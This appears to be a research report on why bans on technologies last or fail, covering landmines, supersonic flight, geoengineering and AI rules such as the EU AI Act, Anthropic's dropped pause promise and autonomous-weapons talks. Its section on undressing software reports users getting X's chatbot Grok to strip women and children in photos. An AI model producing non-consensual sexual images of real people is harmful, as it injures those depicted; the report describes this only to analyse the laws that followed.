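Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports that the Finnish army will first convert directional mines it already has, which spray fragments one way, to work with tripwires. The treaty lets members keep such a mine if a soldier sets it off, but bans it if the victim does. Finland could therefore obey the treaty for 14 years while keeping mines that needed only a tripwire to become banned weapons.

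New production will take longer. Finland's armed forces plan to buy a million mines for about €100 million, or €100 each, the Russian edition of The Moscow Times reported in October. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the government is moving to restart domestic production. According to the Swedish study, Finnish training should begin in late 2026 and the mines should be fully operational by the end of 2027.

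Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern frontier within 48 hours, according to Polskie Radio. The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for 'East Shield' amid Russian threat* reports that the state-owned manufacturer Belma expects Polish demand for 5–6 million mines, though that total includes anti-tank mines, which the treaty never covered. Lithuania plans to order tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines, according to its deputy defence minister, quoted by LRT (2025). None of the five countries is known to have laid anti-personnel mines yet, so the ban has lasted slightly longer there in practice than in law.

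The treaty still restricts their allies. Sweden leads NATO's land force in Finland, but under its reading of the treaty, Swedish troops can't transport Finnish mines, help plan operations that use them, or operate where they have been laid. Swedish personnel who did any of this could face criminal charges.

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use and production. European exits from the mine ban treaty can't have caused the rise, because the first took effect in the last days of that year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes it mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belonged to the treaty. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many armies the ban never covered than of whether its members obeyed it.

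### How well does the account fit?

Scharre and Lamberth's criteria do separate the two weapons:

| Criterion | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, with dazzlers as a substitute | High for a country that fears a land invasion |
| Perceived horribleness | High, because the injury is permanent blindness | High, because mines kill civilians long after a war |
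| Clarity | A short rule about what the weapon is for | A simple rule with exceptions in the definitions |
| Ability to comply | Easy | Easy in peacetime, harder under threat |
| Ability to check others | No inspections | No inspections, but reports on stockpiles |
| Countries needed | Few had the weapon | Almost any army can make or buy mines |

Writing three years before the exits, they counted the mine ban as largely successful. They also warned that a ban can collapse when technology or politics changes, and most members have stayed, so the exits don't refute them. But their account explains failures better than it predicts them, because military value is hard to measure in advance. Inferring a weapon's military value from whether armies give it up makes the argument circular.

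The mine ban fits badly with their claim that states stick to a ban mainly because they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind, and that a ban's legal status has little or no effect. Russia never joined the treaty and kept its mines, so breaking the ban would not have given it a weapon it lacked. Yet Lithuania went without mines for 22 years and Poland for 13. Something else restrained them, perhaps the wish to be seen as good members of the European Union and NATO, or the belief that a Russian invasion was unlikely. The Swedish case also suggests that legal status matters more than claimed, at least for soldiers who could be prosecuted.

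### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so one flight across the United States could disturb people all along its route. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by producing more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms.

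The FAA banned civil flight above the speed of sound, or Mach 1, in 1973 to prevent the noise of sonic booms. It restricted speed because speed was easier to check than noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time couldn't say how much sonic boom was acceptable, and regulators couldn't reliably monitor or control it. The agency also created special authorisations for test flights, partly so that future designers could show that supersonic flight needn't cause a boom on the ground.

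The ban on supersonic flight was about as easy to enforce as a ban can be. Thousands of people would hear a violation, and only an airline or manufacturer with a certified aircraft could commit one. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, served New York and Washington for decades, but its pilots had to slow to below the speed of sound before reaching the coast.

The ban may have prevented few flights in its early years, since airlines bought only 14 Concordes and Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971. It probably had a larger effect on what manufacturers tried to build. Without routes such as New York to Los Angeles, a company had less reason to spend billions on a quieter aircraft. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa's summary of the AI Impacts case studies, describes the same effect in nuclear power. Companies built fewer plants, so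 they learned less about making them cheap and safe, and the plants stayed uncompetitive.

The FAA considered new noise rules for supersonic aircraft in 1986 and proposed some in 1990, but withdrew them four years later. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban, and the FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, aircraft could exceed Mach 1 if the pressure of the boom at ground level was at most 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a fifteenth of Concorde's.

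Pilots can already keep the sonic boom from reaching the ground by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air below, which bends the shock waves back upward before they reach the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in early 2025.

The proposal would turn the ban into a licence requirement, under which an operator would have to prove to the FAA that its flights met the noise limit and could then fly without asking permission each time. The public comment period closed on 17 August (Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026)). The FAA also plans a second rule on take-off and landing noise and hopes to finish both by mid-2027 (AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*). Congress has been considering its own bill (Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes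 New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026)). The 1973 ban remains in force after 53 years.

Unlike the export limit on computers, the Mach 1 limit never moved, because no consumer product exceeded it. Breaking the ban is still extremely expensive, but the ban is ending because engineers have found a way to fly faster than Mach 1 without most of the harm. None of the earlier bans illustrates this reason as clearly. The engineering gave the government an argument for repeal, but the decision to use it was political, and the FAA could have moved to a noise limit earlier or kept the ban for longer.

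### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most studied method is spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms a thin haze. AI Impacts estimates that this could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by the middle of the century and cost $1–10 billion a year, which dozens of governments could afford.

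AI Impacts concludes that climate scientists and campaign groups have effectively prevented the research that would have to precede geoengineering. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, but for three decades most avoided it, partly for fear that it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. A few respected people were enough to maintain this taboo and later to end it. AI Impacts dates its end to 2006, and Korzekwa credits the editor of a leading climate journal with breaking it. Korzekwa says the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

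Outdoor geoengineering experiments remained rare. Harvard researchers planned to test equipment on a balloon over Sweden in 2021, but dropped the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. The university ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles. Korzekwa points out that opponents cite the lack of evidence that geoengineering is safe, while their opposition prevents anyone from gathering that evidence.

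The restraint on geoengineering is less impressive than the estimate of trillions makes it look. Korzekwa finds it unsurprising that nobody has deployed the technology yet, because it would work within months or years and the costs of warming are still fairly low. A government that wants it can therefore wait. It is also unclear how much any one country would benefit, and a country that went ahead could expect its neighbours to blame it for droughts. The lack of research is better evidence that the norm has worked than the lack of deployment is, since experiments would have been useful decades before anyone needed the results.

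Since 2022 a few people have ignored the norm. That year an independent British researcher sent up a balloon that released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched two small balloons in Mexico without asking the government, then moved to the United States and sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. These flights had no measurable effect on the climate. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it released roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, as much as nearly 40 billion flights like the British one, and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two.

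Cheap balloons can therefore break the norm, but they can't cool the planet significantly, which is what the norm was meant to prevent. That would require a fleet of high-altitude aircraft working for years, which other countries would notice. As with embryo editing, universities held back because they depend on funders and ethics committees, but start-ups went ahead because they need only an investor. A better-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, though it says it will deploy them only for governments. Britain's research agency ARIA has committed about £57 million to the field, including some small outdoor experiments.

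The laws came after the breaches. Mexico said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. In 2024 Tennessee outlawed the release of substances intended to change the weather or the intensity of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed their own bans in 2025. Florida's penalties are up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The start-ups were only part of the reason for these bills, because many supporters believed that the white trails behind ordinary airliners came from a secret spraying programme.

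Tennessee and Florida gave up almost nothing by banning geoengineering, since nobody in either state was making a living from it. The bans can stop someone from releasing particles from a balloon locally, but they can't stop a foreign government from releasing them in the stratosphere over another continent, and those particles would spread above Florida within months.

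## How have bans on AI uses and capabilities fared so far?

In the cases covered here, legislatures have kept their AI bans, while regulators and companies have dropped most of theirs. But the legislatures' bans are the newest, and officials have barely begun to enforce them, so their survival so far is weak evidence that they will last.

| Rule | Began | Who can enforce it | Legal life by December 2026 | Status |
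|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's promise not to build AI for weapons | June 2018 | Google | 6 years 8 months | Dropped February 2025 |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | March 2023 | Data protection authority | 4 weeks | Lifted April 2023 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause training | September 2023 | Anthropic | 2 years 5 months | Dropped February 2026 |
| Eight practices banned by the EU's AI Act | February 2025 | EU and national authorities | 22 months | In force |
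| AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois | July and August 2025 | State regulators | 17 and 16 months | No known repeal |
| AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, in the EU | December 2026 | EU and national authorities | 3 days | In force |

### The EU's list of banned practices

Three of the eight practices that the AI Act has banned since February 2025 involve identifying or sorting people by their faces and bodies, including live scanning by police. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the other five:

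- manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of the score
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, based only on a profile
- reading people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons

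The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, research on products that aren't yet on the market, and purely personal use.

For the first 18 months, hardly anyone could enforce these bans. The Future of Privacy Forum says they became enforceable in August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. Both dates have some basis in the Act, since its chapter on fines applied from August 2025 and its chapter on market surveillance from August 2026. Many countries were also slow to choose an enforcer. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of 27 countries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

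A year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under them. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices, in telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). No fine for breaking the bans is publicly known.

It is hard to tell whether the bans have changed behavior. The Commission reviewed 3,791 AI incidents, mostly from press reports, and found some that the bans seemed to cover, such as emotion recognition at work. But it gave no count, many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and 13 of the 17 months it studied came before the bans began. Some of the bans may also have cost companies little, because few European firms were selling social scores, just as Tennessee had no geoengineering industry.

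In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which are legal but regulated. Those duties now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that hadn't set up their authorities. The same shortage of authorities had not delayed the bans, since a ban can take effect without anyone to enforce it, while a system of approvals needs someone to grant them.

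The amendment kept the original eight bans and added two, although as recently as May 2025 most of the member states the Commission consulted had seen no need to change the list. One country had suggested banning AI systems meant for making malware, but the Commission thought other laws covered the risk and promised only to monitor it.

### Software that undresses people

The new bans cover AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission hadn't included either ban in its November 2025 proposal. A few weeks later, users of the social network X began getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and sometimes children in photos that other people had posted. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks, and X restricted the feature. Members of the European Parliament then pressed for a ban, and Parliament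 approved the amended law in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The bans began to apply on 2 December.

The law lets companies develop a model that is able to make such images. They break it by releasing a system in either of two situations:

- They intend it to make the forbidden images.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images out of it, and the company hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this, such as cleaning the training data or filtering what comes out.

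The law judges those measures against the state of the art. The export limits on computers failed because ordinary products overtook a fixed number, and this law has no such number. But companies are also less certain about what they must do, and a regulator who wants to fine one will have to argue about what was reasonable at the time.

The ban is weakest against people who make the images at home. Free image models run on a computer with a good graphics card, so in the compliance model *C* is close to zero, and *p* is too if the person never shares the result. Stanciuc reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. However, the Act's exemption for personal use may exclude private individuals, in which case only national criminal law would apply to them. A separate EU directive gives countries until June 2027 to criminalize publishing such images when this is likely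 to cause serious harm, but it doesn't require them to punish someone who only makes the images.

Developers of open models also get some leeway. If people get around the safeguards, the developer has to respond only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. The European Union gives open-source releases as an example, where the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

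American law on intimate deepfakes concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has also made it a crime to create such an image of an adult, even if nobody else sees it. In December 2025 the British government announced that it would ban the tools used to make these images.

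Most people who use these tools, though, find an app or website rather than run their own models, so governments can restrict access through the companies that distribute those apps and sites. On the day the EU ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how the apps reach users through their services and what they have done about it.

The companies have had mixed success keeping the apps out. Both app stores already had rules against them in January 2026, when the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store. Apple removed 28 after the group contacted it. Hosts and payment firms have sometimes done more with a single decision. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for fake celebrity pornography, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. That month Civitai, a site where people share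 image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024, and within about a year ten had gone offline or blocked Californians. But closures are a poor measure of use, because visitors can move to another site. The publication Indicator examined 85 such sites in mid-2025 and estimated that they had averaged a combined 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous half-year. Most of the laws came into force later, so the figure can serve as a baseline. If the number of visitors from Europe hasn't fallen well below that baseline by the end of 2027, the EU's ban will have failed at the part of the problem it was best placed to solve.

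### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on Italians' personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The authority then listed the changes it required, including a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making enough of these changes.

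The block lost its effect before it legally ended, at least for programmers. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with users in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools that hide a computer's location, which probably explains the recovery.

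Within days the block had failed to keep Italians from using chatbots, but it got OpenAI to change its practices, which was the authority's aim. The authority could make demands because OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe. In January 2025 it also ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek had less reason to negotiate, and anyone in Italy could still download its open-weight models.

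### AI therapy

Nevada and Illinois banned AI therapy in the summer of 2025, after psychologists warned that chatbots were posing as therapists. Nevada forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for paperwork but can't let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

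Some companies obeyed at once, including Slingshot AI, which blocked its therapy chatbot, Ash, in Illinois. Others had the easier option of changing how they described their products, because the laws depend heavily on those descriptions. Earkick, which had called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor", told the Associated Press in 2025 that it now used the phrase "chatbot for self care".

The bans also do little about general chatbots. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist, but people can still talk to it about depression. As with New York's ban on ChatGPT in schools, officials can enforce the rule well against the products it names without affecting most of the behaviour that worried them.

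The European Commission considered the same problem and decided to collect evidence before proposing anything more. One member state had asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and other respondents to a consultation had also raised them. The Commission answered that medical device rules already cover chatbots that claim to treat illness, and that the ban on manipulation could cover the worst of the others.

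### Computing thresholds in law

The EU, the United States, California and New York have all written AI rules that set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model. Developers who train a model above the threshold take on extra duties, but none of the rules bans them from doing so.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026,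 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

President Biden set a threshold ten times higher in an executive order of October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after just under 15 months. No model released in that time is known to have passed the threshold, so the reporting duty ended around when it would have begun to matter.

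California revived the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a law that took effect in January 2026. Developers who train models above it must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the threshold could disappear again.

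When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in December 2023, perhaps two models exceeded it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A rule meant for a handful of companies could soon cover dozens. Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest one so far. That would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

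The EU's training-compute threshold covers more models over time, but algorithmic progress also allows increasingly capable models to fall below it. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5, for example, is below the threshold although it is more capable than GPT-4, which is above it.

Some thresholds are easier to revise than others. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless Parliament or the member states object, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if the model seems dangerous enough. But the EU can add a practice to its list of bans only by passing another law. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

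### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies wrote rules for dangerous models before legislatures did, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the laws in the EU, California and New York. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

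Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. It relies instead on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and published risk reports, some of which outsiders review. TIME reported that the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

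Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead and the world is no safer.

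That may be right, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. If it was always going to pause only when others did, its original promise was much weaker than it seemed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

There is no known case of the promise stopping a training run. In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the next level of safeguards, so it added them and released the model. The policy did make the company prepare the safeguards in time. Nobody can know whether the company would have paused if they hadn't been ready.

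Amazon and Microsoft have kept their pauses on selling facial recognition to police for more than six years, which suggests voluntary limits can last when they cost a company little revenue. Police were a small market for both companies, while training stronger models is Anthropic's main business. In the compliance model, *B* grew every year as the race became more valuable, and the only penalty was criticism.

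### Promises about military use

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. It removed the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By mid-2025 it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

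Anthropic let the US military use its models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused two days after its new scaling policy took effect. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

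Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because of competition in the same week that it kept refusing two military uses at the risk of losing its government business. Refusing those uses loses it some contracts, while pausing could lose it its place among the leading developers. But the refusal alone couldn't prevent such uses, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said the deal contained similar limits.

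### Autonomous weapons

No treaty bans weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Since 2012, US military policy has required senior officials to review most such weapons before anyone develops or uses them, which is a licence requirement by the test used here.

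The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement on killer robots to begin in 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed this at a conference in Geneva in November. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

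Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but that by two in the morning on the last night, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by 3:30 the draft contained neither. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

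Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block an agreement. Members did agree to ban blinding lasers in 1995, when no army depended on them. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up because the largest military powers are developing them and expect them to be useful. Activists say drones able to attack on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Supporters of a ban want it in place before the weapons become common.

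Løvold concludes that countries that want binding rules will have to negotiate them outside the convention. Supporters of the mine ban did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce one, and their treaty was signed 14 months after they launched the effort. The large military powers that stayed out of that treaty would probably stay out of a new one too.

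## Which features went with long-lasting bans?

The price of breaking a ban is, on its own, a poor guide to how long the ban lasts. Armies have not adopted blinding lasers, although they are cheap, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even as training a leading model became more expensive.

The table compares thirteen bans by other features that might affect how long a ban lasts. It leaves out the EU's AI bans and the state laws on AI therapy, which are too new to judge. The entries for effective life and norms are judgements, and someone else could reasonably fill in some of them differently.

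| Ban | Legal life | Effective life | Cost of a breach | Who could do it | Would others notice? | Chokepoint | Who gains from repeal | Legal form | Norm among those able to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | 24 years | 15 years for individuals, 24 for ordinary products | Near zero from 1991 | Anyone with a computer | Companies yes, individuals no | Large US software firms | Software firms, banks | Licences, growing exceptions | Weak |
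| Fast computer exports | Decades, in force | A few years at most per limit | Fell to the price of a desktop | Computer makers, then anyone linking machines | Sometimes | Weakened over time | Computer makers | Threshold | Weak |
| AI chips for China | 4 years, in force | Partial | High per chip | Sellers and smugglers | Sometimes | Nvidia, TSMC | Nvidia, Chinese AI firms | Threshold, licences | Weak |
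| Drone flights for business | 9.5 years | About 7.5 years | $679 by 2013 | Any drone owner | Usually | None | Film and property firms | Policy notice, then exemptions | Weak |
| Drone flights beyond sight | Over 10 years, in force | Over 10 years for companies, unknown for hobbyists | Zero for owners | Millions of owners | Companies yes, hobbyists no | None | Delivery firms | Ban with waivers | Mixed |
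| Facial recognition (12 US bans) | 1 to 7 years, eight in force | Partial | A few dollars or nothing | Police with a helpful neighbour | Rarely | City purchasing | Police, vendors | Local and state law | Weak among police |
| Births from edited embryos | 11 years (US), 27 (Oviedo) | About 11 years | About $5,000, plus IVF | Skilled labs with a clinic | Rarely | Fertility clinics | Few couples, start-ups | Yearly rider, criminal law, treaty | Strong |
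| Blinding lasers | 28 years, in force | 28 years | A few hundred dollars | Most armies | Yes | None | Almost nobody | Treaty defined by purpose | Strong |
| Anti-personnel mines | 27 years, in force | 13 to 27 years for members | A few dollars to €100 | Almost any army | Sometimes | None | Armies that fear invasion | Treaty, total ban | Strong, now weaker near Russia |
| Supersonic flight over land | 53 years, in force | 53 years | Billions of dollars | A few firms | Always | FAA certification | Aircraft makers | Speed limit | Barely needed |
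| Solar geoengineering | Almost no law until 2024 | About 30 years for research | Billions a year at useful scale | Dozens of governments | Yes, at scale | Universities, funders | Unclear | Informal norm | Strong until 2006 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 weeks | Days | Near zero | Anyone online | Rarely | OpenAI | OpenAI, users | Regulator's order | Weak |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | 2.4 years | Never tested | High and rising | Anthropic | Probably | Anthropic | Anthropic | Voluntary promise | Weak under competition |

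### Does cheapness predict failure?

Nine of these bans could each be broken for about $5,000 or less at some point while they were in force. For embryo editing, this counts only the editing itself. Five of the nine still prevented most of the forbidden activity for at least ten years, if one counts encryption in ordinary products and drone flights by companies. Two of the four bans on expensive activities, those on supersonic flight and geoengineering, did too, so the share was about half in both groups.

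Price matters more in combination with demand and visibility. Among the cheap activities, the cases sort roughly like this:

| | Breaches are easy to see | Breaches are easy to hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Many want to do it** | Companies obey and press for repeal (encryption in browsers, drones for business) | People break the rule while it stays law (PGP, ChatGPT in Italy) |
| **Few want to do it** | The ban holds (blinding lasers) | The ban mostly holds, with a rare reckless breach (edited embryos) |

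Once a banned technology is cheap, demand for it seems to determine whether the ban fails, and the visibility of its use seems to determine how. Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the encryption rules for almost nine years after PGP appeared, and most companies stayed away from commercial drone flights for nearly as long. Obeying was a burden on these companies, which gave them a reason to lobby, while Italians who disguised their location to reach ChatGPT had no need to.

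Finland and Poland had more reason to want landmines after Russia invaded Ukraine. The mine ban treaty has no inspectors, so either government could have tried to hide a stockpile. Both instead gave notice and left the treaty, as one would expect of governments that train thousands of conscripts or soldiers and answer to a parliament.

These features don't perfectly separate the bans that lasted from those that didn't. Austin's police rarely had others run face searches for them, and most drone pilots near Daytona Beach stayed below the altitude ceiling, though neither group had much to fear from breaking the rules. Some people follow a rule just because it is the rule, and a model based only on costs and penalties doesn't account for them.

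Inspections are the strongest kind of visibility, but they don't guarantee that a ban will last either. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They argue that without enforcement, nothing slows a treaty's collapse when trust breaks down. Yet the blinding-laser protocol has lasted 28 years without inspections, while New START, which let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, lasted 15 years and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

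That comparison is biased against inspections, because governments demand them for the weapons they most want to keep. According to Wan and colleagues, the most durable inspection systems were set up when rivals had a great deal to lose if the other side cheated secretly and had no other way to detect it.

### Why encryption spread and edited embryos didn't

Encryption and embryo editing are the sharpest contrast in the table. Both became cheap, and an outsider can't easily detect either. But by 2000 anyone in the world could get strong encryption, while eight years after He Jiankui's announcement, only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos.

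Demand explains a lot of this. Every bank and online shop had a use for encryption, whereas embryo editing would help only a few couples who can't get what they need from IVF and screening.

How easily a capability can be copied also affects how long a ban lasts. Phil Zimmermann had to release PGP only once, and after that each new user needed just a copy. He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, but another clinic would have to repeat the whole procedure with its own embryos, doctors and willing parents. A software ban can therefore fail the first time somebody breaks it, whereas a ban on a medical procedure can survive a breach because each further case takes nearly as much work as the first.

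The two breaches also had opposite effects on the law. The United States loosened its export rules after the Zimmermann case, while China toughened its criminal code after He Jiankui's. Programmers in several countries had helped spread PGP, but few scientists defended the births of the edited babies. The harm from embryo editing was also easier to see, because a badly edited embryo can become a child with an inherited disease, whereas someone who uses PGP badly mostly endangers their own messages.

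*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists features that AI shares with cryptography: both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Each feature makes a ban harder to maintain. Embryo editing, by contrast, needs a specialised laboratory and human eggs, and has few legitimate uses so far.

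### Chokepoints, and who profits from repeal

A chokepoint makes a ban easier to enforce, but two of the longest-lasting bans in the table, on blinding lasers and mines, never had one. Chokepoints can also create powerful opponents of the ban. The US government could keep strong encryption out of ordinary products because a few American companies sold most of them, and those companies then led the campaign for repeal. Nvidia is in a similar position today.

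A chokepoint's reliability seems to depend on whether the people who control it would profit from a breach. A fertility clinic is a more reliable chokepoint for the embryo-editing ban because it would gain little from breaking the ban and could lose its licence. City purchasing offices have the same advantage because the officials who sign facial recognition contracts earn nothing from the searches.

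Organised companies stood to gain large sales from an end to the bans on encryption exports, fast computers, AI chips and commercial drone flights. Governments lifted or loosened all four. The bans on edited embryos and blinding lasers had no such opponents for most of their duration.

Two cases fit this pattern less well. Makers of facial recognition lobbied hard, but most of the city bans survived, perhaps because a single city is a small customer. Supersonic aircraft makers would also gain from repeal, and the ban has lasted through several generations of them, but for most of that time they had no aircraft to sell, so they had less to lobby with than Netscape did.

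Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog suggests some earlier signs of restraint: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Supersonic airliners had most of these features and encryption had none. The lack of profitable intermediate uses may matter most, because an industry that already earns money from a milder version of the technology can pay for lobbyists.

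### Does it matter how lawmakers write the ban?

Both of the facial recognition bans with sunset clauses ended when the clause came due, while only two of the other ten ended. If sunset clauses made no difference, there would be about a 9% chance that the four bans that ended included both of these. The evidence that a right to sue helps bans last is weaker. Five of the six bans that clearly gave people this right survive, compared with three of the other six. If the right made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 27% of the time.

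Sunset clauses don't always shorten a rule's life. *Lasting Legislation* describes how more than a hundred of them applied to American tax laws at the start of this century, and Congress renewed some of the most important of those laws in 2010. Many taxpayers would have noticed if their tax cuts had expired, but nobody's taxes go up when a ban on surveillance software lapses.

Riders avoid this problem because they are attached to spending bills that Congress has to pass. The rider barring federal money for research that destroys embryos has lasted thirty years.

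A ban may also pass only because it includes a sunset clause. The legal scholar Gersen notes that temporary laws have a long history, and examines how Congress used them to respond to newly recognised risks after the attacks of September 2001. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras was also a temporary response to a newly recognised risk. If the alternative was no ban, the sunset clause made a three-year ban possible.

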